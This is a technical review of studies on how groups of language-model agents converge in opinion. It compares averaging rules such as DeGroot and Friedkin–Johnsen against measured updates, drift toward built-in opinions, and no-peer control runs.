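In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues (2026) also fixed the weights in advance and found that the agents' opinions themselves stayed close to the prediction. Groups of 12 and 23 agents, all running the model gpt-oss-120b, had to work out which of three films a series of tags described. In each of 15 rounds, an agent saw a new tag and revised its probabilities for the films. It then saw its neighbours' revised probabilities and revised its own again.

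The predicted rule resembles the one Uribe and Jadbabaie studied, in which agents average log-odds and also update on new evidence. Firsova and colleagues gave every visible opinion equal weight. They asked the model about the tags separately to find out how strongly each tag should count. The average distance between predicted and actual beliefs stayed about the same over the 15 rounds, so the errors did not build up.

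However, the agents read lists of probabilities and had to produce another list, a task much closer to arithmetic than arguing about bitcoin is. The tags also mostly pointed to the right film, *Pulp Fiction*, so agents who weighted their neighbours quite differently would have become confident of the same answer. We can therefore learn little about the weights from the later rounds.

### Fitting the weights afterwards

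Other researchers let the agents talk first and then look for the weights that best reproduce their opinions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, used a made-up topic, "What kind of person is Noah?", so that the models would have little prior knowledge of it. Five copies of a model started with stances ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative and talked for 20 rounds. The researchers prompted them to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions. In separate runs for the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, each agent's prompt also included its first opinion.

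| Model | Residual, DeGroot | Residual, Friedkin–Johnsen | Self-trust | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Large | 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

The residuals are sums of squared errors, so smaller values mean a better fit. The last two columns come from the Friedkin–Johnsen fits. Self-trust is the average self-weight within W, and susceptibility is one minus the initial-opinion anchor. All five models were highly susceptible to peer influence, with average anchors between 0.02 and 0.18. Both rules fitted DeepSeek V3 best and Mistral Large worst.

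The residuals do not show which rule is better, because the two columns come from different conversations with different prompts. That difference is the only reason Friedkin–Johnsen fits worse here. DeGroot's rule is a special case of Friedkin–Johnsen, so on the same data Friedkin–Johnsen always fits at least as well.

The weights are also uncertain. Twenty rounds with five agents give 95 updates for fitting the Friedkin–Johnsen rule's 25 free parameters. Once the agents nearly agree, almost any set of weights predicts little change, so the later rounds barely help to determine the weights. He and colleagues also ran a group that mixed all five models. DeepSeek V3's weight on Qwen 2.5 was 76 percent in the DeGroot fit and zero in the Friedkin–Johnsen fit. The change in prompt may have changed DeepSeek's behaviour that much, but poorly determined weights could produce the same difference.

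*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) used more data and tested predictions as well as fits. Groups of agents, each group running one of six models, discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and each agent reported a probability for every option. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule fitted these probabilities with an average R² between 0.851 and 0.982, depending on the model and the question set. When fitted only to rounds 0 to 7, it predicted rounds 8 to 10 with an R² between 0.766 and 0.968. Ministral-3-14B had the lowest R² in both tests. Refitting the parameters after each new round improved the predictions slightly, which suggests that the weights were not quite constant.

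In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) fitted the same rule to five-agent groups, with a typical error of about 0.04 in each probability. But the best-fitting weights varied widely from question to question, and more confident agents tended to get more influence. The theorem for changing links allows such variation if the weights stay above a fixed minimum. The variation is still a problem for a designer, because a halving time calculated from one question may be wrong for the next.

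### Predicting levels and predicting changes

A high R² can be easier to get than it seems. Suppose an agent's probability for some answer climbs from 0 to 1 over ten rounds, in steps that alternate between 0.05 and 0.15. Always predicting that the next value will equal the current one gives an R² of 0.85, about the same as the lowest fit that Abedini and colleagues report. The R² is high because the errors are small compared with the whole climb, even though every prediction assumes no change. Scored on the changes instead, the same predictions have an R² of −4, much worse than always predicting the average change.

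Abedini and colleagues predicted up to three rounds ahead, which is harder than predicting one round ahead. But they note that their groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so there may have been little movement left to predict in rounds 8 to 10.

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) measured how well the rules fit changes in the agents' opinions. Three agents in a ring diagnosed a disease from its symptoms over five rounds, with 30 runs for each of three models. The average R² was between 0.12 and 0.30 for DeGroot's rule and between 0.30 and 0.37 for Friedkin–Johnsen. When they fitted the rules to some runs of a case and predicted another run of the same case, the R² for both rules was between 0.04 and 0.13.

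The best of these predictions was for gpt-oss-20b, whose behaviour Pokharel and Dantu describe as essentially linear consensus. On gpt-oss-20b, DeGroot's rule beat their more elaborate model with a hidden anchor, but it accounted for only 13 percent of the variation in the changes.

Low scores on changes do not rule out the averaging view. In an average run, gpt-oss-20b's probabilities for the correct disease stayed within a range of only 0.12, and the agents stated these probabilities themselves, so rounding and chance could account for much of the movement. Averaging could describe the group's general direction but predict individual steps badly, and a designer who only wants to know when the group will agree may not need more than that. But in that case, an R² of 0.95 on levels is not evidence that the individual steps are averages.

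### Agreement without being told to agree

The view would cover few real systems if models converged only because prompts told them to average. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) ran debates on 362 topics between two Llama-3.2-3B agents, with a moderator and no instruction to agree. One debater played an analyst who relied on evidence, and the other an ethicist who relied on values. Reza represented their final positions as vectors and measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The similarity averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 in seven-round debates.

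Those numbers are high partly because texts on the same topic tend to be similar even when their writers disagree. In a debate about film critics that Reza presents as a failure, similarity went from 0.793 after the first round to 0.770 after the third. In one of the most successful debates, about abolishing US airport security screening, it rose from 0.715 to 1.000. The average of 0.88 therefore shows some convergence, but much less than it would on an opinion scale where 0 means complete disagreement.

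The tendency to converge also depends on the agents' roles. When Reza told two gpt-oss-20B agents to be contrarian, they struggled to converge, and many debates ended with similarities between 0.3 and 0.7. More debates converged when a moderator actively sought common ground. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) cast models as the jurors of a courtroom film. The most common outcome was a hung jury, and only Llama-4-Scout produced a verdict. So agents often converge without being told to, but a designer can't count on it.

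### What a fitted anchor predicts

Even a perfect fit over ten rounds would not show that the conditions of the consensus theorems hold, because the weights and links could behave differently in later rounds. This matters little if the group will only ever run for ten rounds on similar questions. A perfect fit also would not show that every update is an average. Dhayalkar measured models' update rules directly and found that they break the averaging assumptions.

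A good Friedkin–Johnsen fit has a further consequence, which is easy to miss when it appears as support for averaging. If the anchors are real, the rule usually predicts that the agents will never fully agree. We can calculate how much disagreement should remain in He and colleagues' groups if every agent has the average values in the table and divides its other weight within W equally among its four peers. Averaging by W alone would multiply disagreement by μ = s − (1 − s)/4 per round, where s is the self-trust. With an anchor a, disagreement settles where the part that averaging removes equals the part that the anchor restores. The share of the original disagreement that remains is

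a / (1 − (1 − a) μ)

This is 19 percent for GPT-4o mini and 13 percent for DeepSeek V3, the model the rule fits best. More rounds would not reduce it. It is only about 2 percent for Mistral Large, but the rule fits that model worst.

Bause and colleagues noticed the conflict in their own results. Their agents consistently agreed by the final round, which the researchers call unexpected under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule unless the agents have little or no anchor. If the anchors are close to zero, the agents can still be described as averagers. Agreement is also possible if only one agent in a group has an anchor, because the others then move all the way to that agent's first opinion. This would fit their finding that influence is concentrated in a few agents and that the most stubborn tend to have the most. In that case, the group's final opinion would not combine what the other agents knew.

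## The case that the assumptions fail

It is hard to tell how any one message affected an agent from a rule fitted to a whole discussion, because by the later rounds every agent has influenced every other. Dhayalkar measured single exchanges instead. He gave a language model a claim and an answer it had supposedly already given, showed it one peer's answer, and read its new opinion from the probabilities of the digits in its reply. The models broke all three assumptions he tested, and he concludes that classical consensus theory fails for groups of language models. His measurements rule out exact averaging, but agents can reach agreement without it.

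### One exchange at a time

Dhayalkar tested the eight open models, which had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, on fifteen true claims, fifteen popular myths (that goldfish remember things for three seconds, for example) and fifteen open questions. Each prompt looked like a chat in which the model had already answered with a number such as 35. The user then reported another participant's estimate and asked the model to update its own. The model's opinion and its peer's each took seven values from 0.05 to 0.95, which makes 49 pairs.

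The peer's message came in four wordings. The neutral one gave only the estimate, the assertive one expressed certainty about it, and the hedged one presented it as a guess. The verbose one was as long as the hedged one but expressed neither certainty nor doubt, to test whether length alone mattered. That makes 8,820 exchanges per model. The total across the eight models, including readings with no peer message, is 73,080.

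For each exchange Dhayalkar computed the realized weight:

r = (new opinion − own opinion) / (peer's opinion − own opinion)

An agent at 0.2 that hears 0.8 from a peer and moves to 0.35 has an r of 0.25. If it ignores the peer, r is 0, and if it adopts the peer's opinion, r is 1. A negative r means it moved away from the peer's opinion, and an r above 1 means it moved past it.

Dhayalkar's three assumptions are that a new opinion stays within the range of the visible ones, that an exchange preserves the mean of the two opinions when both agents update, and that a message's wording does not affect its weight.

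### How often models leave the range

| Model | Out of range | Out of range, against own drift | Negative r | Drift, true claims | Drift, myths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
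| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

The last two columns give the average change in the mean of the two opinions per exchange.

Dhayalkar's out-of-range count includes pairs that start with equal opinions, which inflate the count but can't explain most of it. In 7 of the 49 pairs, or 14.3 percent of the exchanges, the agent and its peer hold the same opinion, so the range is a single point and any movement leaves it. If all of these exchanges counted as exits, which is the least favourable case, then among the remaining exchanges 9 percent of new opinions were still out of range for Qwen2.5-3B, 63 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and between 23 and 38 percent for the other six models.

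The scale also produces some false exits. Prompts state opinions as percentages, but the reading is the two-digit answer divided by 99, so a model that repeats "95" with certainty gets a reading of 0.960. If its peer is at 0.50, the model appears to have moved away from the peer even though its answer has not changed. These errors never exceed 0.01, so a small tolerance would remove them, but Dhayalkar does not state one.

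Tolerance matters a good deal in the larger models that Pokharel and Dantu studied. They counted runs in which some agent's probability for the correct disease rose or fell outside the group's starting range. With a tolerance of 0.02, about three quarters of runs qualified for all three models. With a tolerance of 0.10, the share was 77 percent for Llama-3.1-70B but only 23 percent for Qwen3-32B and 27 percent for gpt-oss-20b. Leaving the range is therefore not confined to very small models, though how far they leave it varies widely. (An agent can stay within the starting range and still leave the narrower range it currently sees, so these figures are not directly comparable with Dhayalkar's.)

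Most of the exits Dhayalkar reports are in the direction the model drifts even when it is asked to reconsider without seeing any peer's answer. Counting only exits against that drift reduces Llama's share from 41.4 to 3.7 percent.

Such drift is often sensible. Dhayalkar wrote the model's "own" opinion into the chat, so the model never formed it. If the chat shows the model giving a 5 percent probability to the claim that water expands when it freezes, and a peer giving 20 percent, an accurate model should answer close to 99 percent. Peers gave only a number, without reasons, so the model had little to use except what it had learned in training. Llama's answers drift up on true claims and down on myths, as an accurate model's would.

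### What a negative weight means

In the 5,040 exchanges per model where the opinions were at least 0.30 apart, r was negative in 4.7 percent (Mistral) to 24.2 percent (Gemma-2-9B) of cases. Equal opinions can't affect these figures, but readings just below zero caused by the scale can. Dhayalkar proves that no weight matrix can reproduce a negative r, because r is the weight on the peer and weights can't be negative. No weight matrix can reproduce an r above 1 either, because the self-weight would be negative, but Dhayalkar treats that case as a matter of choosing better parameters.

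He also calls a negative r "active repulsion", but r can be negative even when the peer attracts the model. Suppose a model at 0.50 would move to 0.60 if asked to reconsider alone, but moves to 0.55 after hearing a peer at 0.20. Then r is 0.05 divided by −0.30, or −0.17, even though the peer's message lowered the model's new opinion from 0.60 to 0.55. Because r is not corrected for this drift, some apparent repulsion will be attraction to the peer, outweighed by a stronger pull in another direction. Probine and colleagues fit a pull of that kind in their groups.

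Genuine repulsion would not rule out agreement either. Xiao and Boyd (2004), in *Fast linear iterations for distributed averaging*, give an exact condition for a group with constant weights to agree on the mean of its starting opinions. Each row and column of the weight matrix W must sum to one, and every eigenvalue apart from a single 1 must have a modulus below one. This condition allows negative weights. In one network of eight agents, the symmetric weights that produce agreement fastest include a weight of −0.1 between the two agents in the middle. In the long run, these weights multiply disagreement by 0.600 per round, compared with 0.655 for the best scheme that gives every link the same weight.

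For a smaller example, let A start at 0.2 and B at 0.8. In every round, A moves away from B by a tenth of the gap, while B moves halfway toward A. The gap shrinks by 40 percent per round, and both approach 0.05, which is below either starting value. If both moved away by a tenth of the gap, it would grow by 20 percent per round. Agreement depends on whether attraction outweighs repulsion across the group, which can't be determined just by counting negative weights.

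### Spreads that sometimes grow

To test groups, Dhayalkar placed 12 copies of a model on a network for eight rounds. The network was a ring, a star, a small world (mostly local links with a few long ones) or a complete graph. In each round, every agent saw one neighbour's opinion in the neutral wording. Each type of network was run with five random starts and four claims, for a total of 80 groups per model. The spread of opinions never grows under exact averaging, but it grew in 5.9 to 25.6 percent of rounds, depending on the model.

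Those percentages count a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 the same as a rise from 0.3 to 0.5, so they don't show how much disagreement returned. Dhayalkar proves that if updates can leave the visible range by δ, the spread can grow by up to 2δ in a round. If the agents also keep closing a share κ of the spread each round, the long-run bound on the spread is 2δ/κ, as shown earlier. Angeli and Bliman, in *Stability of leaderless multi-agent systems. Extension of a result by Moreau*, drop the requirement that opinions stay within the agents' current range, but they need other conditions in its place.

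Dhayalkar then replayed the same meetings with two substitutes for the real models. One was a table of the measured responses, interpolated between the 49 grid points. The other was DeGroot's rule, with each agent moving halfway toward its peer. Given the agents' actual opinions in one round, DeGroot's rule predicted their opinions in the next with an error 1.28 to 4.05 times as large as the table's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to averaging, because Dhayalkar fixed the peer weight at one half instead of fitting it to each model.

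### The mean and the wording

Agents can reach agreement without preserving the mean. The mean is preserved only if the columns of W also sum to one, which DeGroot's rule doesn't require. In the first example with A and B, they agree even though the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

A drifting mean changes where the group ends up. In Dhayalkar's data, a single exchange moved the mean of the two opinions by an average of 0.069 (Qwen2.5-3B) to 0.252 (Qwen2.5-0.5B), depending on the model and ignoring direction. These are large movements for one exchange, and a forecast of the final opinion based on the starting opinions would be badly wrong.

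Wording has a similar role. The theorem for changing links allows the weights to depend on anything, including how confident a message sounds, as long as they stay above a fixed minimum. Two groups with the same network and starting opinions can therefore agree on different values. Dhayalkar simulated this by changing only the wording. Groups based on Qwen2.5-7B ended at an average of 0.763 with neutral messages and 0.732 with verbose ones, but at 0.481 with assertive messages and 0.488 with hedged ones. Verbose messages gave the result closest to neutral for seven of the eight models, so expressed confidence seems to matter more than length. Assertive messages lowered the final average for seven models, perhaps because models give less weight to a claim supported only by "I'm certain", though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. In the most extreme case, rewording moved a Qwen2.5-3B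 group's final average by 0.851.

### Agreement on false claims

Dhayalkar used the interpolated tables for his largest simulations because running 10,000 real models would have cost too much. In each of 30 rounds, every agent responded to one randomly chosen neighbour. He ran 1,620 simulations per model, varying the network, the average starting opinion and the share of stubborn agents. The simulations covered four claims, two of which were myths: that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and that humans use only 10 percent of their brains.

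Groups based on the two smallest Qwen models reliably came to believe the myths. Groups based on Qwen2.5-7B did so in 83 percent of runs, and those based on Gemma-3-4B in 88 percent. The other four models' groups ended below 0.5. The groups of 12 real agents followed the same pattern. Their final averages on the myths were 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.47 for Mistral, 0.35 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.14 for Llama. Qwen2.5-3B's rejection of the myths is less impressive than the other models', because its real groups also ended below 0.5 on the true claim.

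Dhayalkar explains the false beliefs with a proposition about drift. If every exchange raises the group's average opinion by a fixed amount b, the average reaches 1 after at most 1/b rounds, wherever it started. The arithmetic is correct, but the drift isn't fixed. With a drift of +0.248 per exchange, groups based on Qwen2.5-0.5B should reach 1 within about four rounds, but their simulated average ended at 0.946 with neutral messages. The proposition explains Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B even less well. Their average drift on myths is slightly negative, so by the same reasoning their groups should have ended up rejecting the myths.

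The averages in the table cover fifteen myths, four wordings and all 49 pairs of opinions, but a group discusses one myth and spends most of its time in one part of the grid of opinion pairs. If the drift there is upward, the group's opinions rise, whatever the overall average is. They stop rising where the drift reaches zero, which can be well below 1.

The scale also contributes a little to the climb. In the groups of real agents, Dhayalkar rounded each reading to a whole percentage for the next prompt. An agent that was shown "50" and only ever repeated the number in its prompt would get a reading of 0.505, be shown "51" in the next round, and reach about 0.58 after eight rounds. This effect is small compared with the smallest model's drift, but one point per round is about as large as Gemma-3-4B's average drift on myths.

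The two smallest models drift almost equally on true and false claims, which Dhayalkar interprets as agreement with whatever claim they see. A stronger test is to ask about each claim's negation too, since a model that agrees with everything will agree with both. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, did this with pairs of agents that argued in prose about twelve topics. They found that Llama-3.1-8B had a strong tendency to agree with any statement, while Qwen2.5-7B tended to disagree. In Dhayalkar's experiments, however, Llama rejects the myths and Qwen2.5-7B accepts them. A tendency to agree therefore poorly explains Qwen2.5-7B's false beliefs, and how much a model agrees may depend on how it is asked.

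The same tendency was close to zero in the two more capable models that Brockers and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. In those two, the influence of the other agent also tended to outweigh the pull toward the model's default view of the topic. Larger models may thus come closer to averaging than Dhayalkar's did, although both are small by current standards. His own sample shows no steady trend with size. Among the Qwen models, the share of negative weights falls from 21.9 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 8.1 percent at 3 billion, then returns to 21.5 percent at 7 billion. (He ran the 7B model in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have affected it.)

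### Most groups still agreed

The simulated groups usually agreed unless some agents kept their opinions fixed. Dhayalkar counted a run as consensus if the standard deviation of the final opinions was below 0.12. Without these stubborn agents, between 90.7 and 100 percent of each model's runs met this standard, for the six models whose rates he gives. So most groups still agreed even though updates broke the range assumption in a fifth to two fifths of measured exchanges. Shared drift may account for some of that agreement.

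When ten percent of the agents stayed at 0.95 throughout, the consensus rate fell to 16.7 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and to zero for Llama. Some of this drop may come from how consensus is defined. Suppose the calculation includes the stubborn agents, and the other 90 percent agree perfectly on a value m. The standard deviation of the whole group is then 0.3 times the distance from m to 0.95, which exceeds the 0.12 threshold whenever m is below 0.55. A group whose ordinary members all rejected a myth would therefore count as failing to agree.

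The final averages are more informative, and they count against the averaging view. Suppose ten percent of a group are stubborn agents fixed at 0.95, while the ordinary agents start at an average of 0.5 and move halfway toward a randomly chosen agent in every round. The ordinary agents' average would rise by about 0.35, to 0.85, in thirty rounds. In Dhayalkar's simulations, the stubborn agents never moved the final average by more than 0.15.

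### Where groups end and how fast they get there

Dhayalkar claims that the network hardly matters. He measured how well connected it was by algebraic connectivity, which is zero if the network is in separate pieces and grows as the network becomes harder to cut apart. Across his simulations, connectivity and the average number of neighbours together explained no variation in the final average opinion beyond what other factors explained. This seems to contradict Yazici and colleagues, whose groups halved their disagreement at close to the rate predicted from the network.

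But the two studies measured different things. Dhayalkar asked where groups end up, while Yazici and colleagues' halving times show how quickly the members come together. Like Dhayalkar, Yazici and colleagues found that starting opinions and network positions were a poor guide to where groups end up.

Classical theory also predicts Dhayalkar's result. In the simplest scheme that Xiao and Boyd describe, every link has the same small weight α in both directions. Each round multiplies the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement by 1 − αλ₂, where λ₂ is the network's algebraic connectivity. The mean opinion never changes, so connectivity affects how fast the agents converge but not the final value. Dhayalkar's simulated agents listen to one random neighbour at a time, which gives well-connected agents more influence. But if opinions are unrelated to position in the network, the average over 10,000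 agents should still barely depend on the network's structure.

The effect of the starting opinions is a better test of averaging. With exact averaging and no stubborn agents, raising the average starting opinion by 0.1 should raise the average final opinion by about 0.1. The increase was close to zero for the two smallest Qwen models and for Llama, and between 0.017 and 0.049 for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral and the two Gemma models. These increases are clearly too small for averaging on any network.

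In simulations of a different kind of agreement, the network likewise affected how fast agents agreed but rarely changed which option usually won. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents who met in pairs and tried to settle on one of two words. The agents followed response patterns extracted from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. When each agent had only four neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long as when everyone could meet everyone. Yet in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

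Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, and "he" won every run when each agent had only four neighbours. The reversal became stronger as the groups grew, so Passaro and colleagues rule out chance. For a few groups, the network therefore also affects which option the agents settle on.

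## The case that agents average but also return to a built-in opinion

Dhayalkar's groups usually agreed, but their starting opinions had little effect on what they agreed on. That would make sense if, in every round, agents average their peers' opinions and also move partway toward a fixed opinion that comes from outside the discussion, most likely from training. Agreement would then be easier in some groups and impossible in others. Agreement would also be much weaker evidence that the agents had influenced one another.

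### A third term in the rule

Probine and colleagues add this pull to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Let a be the initial-opinion anchor, b the built-in opinion and h the weight on b, all constant over time and equal for all agents:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − a − h) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + a x_i(0) + h b

Suppose first that there is no anchor, so a is zero. Each row of W sums to one, so subtracting b from both sides gives

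x_i(t+1) − b = (1 − h) Σ_j w_ij (x_j(t) − b)

An average of the agents' distances from b cannot exceed the largest of them, so each round multiplies the largest distance by at most 1 − h, and every agent approaches b. This argument holds for any averaging weights, so the agents still agree if links change, disappear permanently or never exist. Links only speed up agreement. Each round multiplies the spread by at most (1 − h) τ(W), where τ(W) is the factor from averaging and 1 − h is the factor from the pull toward b.

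A and B are again at 0.2 and 0.8, with a peer weight of 1/4 in W, a built-in opinion of 0.9 and h = 0.2. The last two columns show the same agents if they never see each other's opinions.

| Round | A, with peer | B, with peer | A, alone | B, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.700 | 0.340 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.596 | 0.692 | 0.452 | 0.836 |
| 3 | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.542 | 0.849 |
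| 10 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.825 | 0.889 |

Both pairs are converging to 0.9, which is above either starting opinion. The peers make the agents agree sooner but don't affect the value they agree on.

Agents with different built-in opinions can't agree in the long run. If they did, all their opinions would approach some value v, and so would any weighted average of them. In the limit, agent i's rule would become v = (1 − h) v + h b_i, so every agent's built-in opinion b_i would have to equal v. For example, if A's built-in opinion is 0.3 and B's is 0.9, with the other numbers unchanged, A settles at 0.5 and B at 0.7. Even if both start at 0.6, they move apart to those values.

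*Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (Proskurnikov, Tempo and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version in which only some agents are pulled toward a built-in opinion. If the weights are constant and every other agent is influenced by one of those agents, directly or through others, the group agrees if and only if all the built-in opinions are the same. The paper also shows that a shared built-in opinion b can be treated as one more agent whose opinion never changes, so the theorem for changing links applies, with b as the leader everyone follows. Different built-in opinions act like several leaders who disagree. If the weights also change, the agents' opinions may never settle, though in the long run they stay within the range of the built-in opinions.

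Agents that share the built-in opinion b still don't fully agree if they are also pulled toward different initial opinions. For agent i, the pull toward x_i(0), with weight a, and the pull toward b, with weight h, combine into a single pull toward (a x_i(0) + h b)/(a + h). These targets differ whenever the initial opinions do, but they are close together if a is small compared with h.

The pull toward b also weakens as opinions approach b, so the group stops there. Under Dhayalkar's constant drift, the group would move all the way to certainty.

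### What the extra term explains

Probine and colleagues tested the rule on groups of 30 agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, in versions with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The agents wrote social media posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each prompt assigned the agent one of five stances and showed it up to ten posts by other agents it followed. A text-comparison model scored each post from −1 to 1 by how much closer it was to a statement for the position than to one against it.

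They fitted eight rules to 24 runs for each combination of model and topic, then used them to predict eight further runs. Four of the rules had no built-in opinion: DeGroot, Friedkin–Johnsen, and a version of each that gave extra weight to similar opinions. Two added a built-in opinion to Friedkin–Johnsen, with and without that extra weight. The last two included a built-in opinion but no peer influence.

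Including a built-in opinion reduced the error in the group's predicted average, added up over a run, by 81 to 88 percent for Llama and 56 to 66 percent for Qwen. For Gemma, the reduction ranged from about 14 percent on climate change to 85 percent on vaccines. Anchors made almost no difference, and giving extra weight to similar opinions reduced the error by at most 15 percent when there was no built-in opinion. Fitting a separate weight for every link also helped little.

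These predictions were almost as accurate without the peers. Removing the peers from the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with a built-in opinion raised its error by at most about 4 percent in any of the nine combinations, and lowered it slightly in two. This is a weak test of peer influence, though, because averaging can bring agents' opinions closer together without changing the group's average.

Consensus theorems are about how far apart opinions are, and the built-in opinion did not help predict this. Adding it to Friedkin–Johnsen raised the error in the predicted variance by 6 to 21 percent in all nine combinations. None of the eight rules includes randomness, so they may all predict too little variation once the agents have nearly converged. The evidence therefore supports b much better as an explanation of where these groups' opinions move than of how closely the agents agree.

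### Nearly 90 percent less disagreement, with almost no peer weight

These are the weights for the fullest of the eight rules:

| Model | Topic | Peers | Self | First opinion | Built-in opinion | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Climate | 0.0812 | 0.6061 | 0.0051 | 0.3075 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 | Gun control | 0.1647 | 0.6621 | 0.0017 | 0.1715 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 | Vaccines | 0.0161 | 0.5985 | 0.0147 | 0.3707 | 0.57 |
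| Llama 3.1 | Climate | 0.0182 | 0.6530 | 0.0203 | 0.3086 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | Gun control | 0.0041 | 0.6686 | 0.0383 | 0.2891 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | Vaccines | 0.0363 | 0.6671 | 0.0353 | 0.2612 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 | Climate | 0.0996 | 0.6969 | 0.0040 | 0.1996 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 | Gun control | 0.0512 | 0.6798 | 0 | 0.2690 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 | Vaccines | 0.1724 | 0.6065 | 0.0015 | 0.2195 | 0.49 |

Take Llama on gun control. If we subtract one agent's update from another's, b cancels. Ignoring the tiny weight on peers, the difference d between the two agents follows

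d(t+1) = 0.6686 d(t) + 0.0383 d(0)

The difference settles at 0.0383/(1 − 0.6686), or about 12 percent, of its starting value. Including the peers changes the result by less than a fifth of a percentage point. So about 88 percent of the disagreement disappears, and the result would have been practically the same if the agents had never read any posts and had kept the 0.4 percent of peer weight for their own current opinions. Someone watching the discussion would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agents had persuaded one another.

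The peers matter far more in Gemma's gun control fit than in Llama's. If all 30 Gemma agents see one another, about 2 percent of the starting disagreement remains after ten rounds. If they give the peer weight to their own current opinions instead, 16 percent remains. For Llama, 13 percent remains either way. The fall in disagreement alone doesn't show how much the peers matter, and neither does the self-weight, which depends partly on how Probine and colleagues divided the discussion into time steps.

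### Running the agents without peers

The direct way to find out how peers affect agents' opinions is to run the same agents without them. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) did this in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, with groups of ten agents over 20 rounds on the topic of subsidies for electric cars. After every round, the agents filled in a questionnaire with six statements, three for subsidies and three against, which gave a score from −1 to 1. In the control runs, they answered the questionnaire repeatedly, with a record of their own earlier answers but no discussion.

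Some groups had moderate personas, such as a rural mechanic with doubts about electric cars. Others had five committed supporters and five committed opponents. The table gives the standard deviation of opinions after 20 rounds. For the groups with moderate personas, it started at 0.47.

| Model | Moderate, discussion | Moderate, alone | Committed, discussion | Committed, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
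| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | not tested | not tested |

With moderate personas, Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much alone as in discussion, so their convergence in discussion isn't evidence that they influenced each other. Disagreement among GPT-4.1 agents fell only modestly in discussion, but it grew without discussion, so peers had a larger effect than the modest fall suggests.

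The result also depends on the personas. With committed personas, every Opus 5 agent stayed on its assigned side when alone, but only 60 percent did in discussion. A no-peer control on one set of prompts therefore can't establish how open a model is to its peers in general.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also fitted several rules to the discussions with moderate personas, including one with a pull toward a common value, but these fits were a poor substitute for the control without discussion. For Opus 5, Friedkin–Johnsen fitted best in all five runs, although discussion hadn't reduced the final disagreement at all. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rule with the common pull fitted best in four of five runs, although its agents stayed further apart without discussion than with it.

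The control has weaknesses. It removed the agents' own writing as well as their peers' messages, and writing an argument might change an agent's answers. Each condition had only three to five runs. Comparing only the final round can also mislead. In the example with A and B, both pairs end up at 0.9 if they run long enough, and the effect of the peers shows only in the earlier rounds.

The same problem arises when agents choose between fixed answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents multiple-choice questions and, where the agents disagreed, asked each to answer again under three conditions. The agents changed 37.0 percent of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9 percent when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6 percent when they also saw their peers' reasoning. Of the answers that changed when agents saw only their peers'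 answers, 55 percent also changed when agents reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer.

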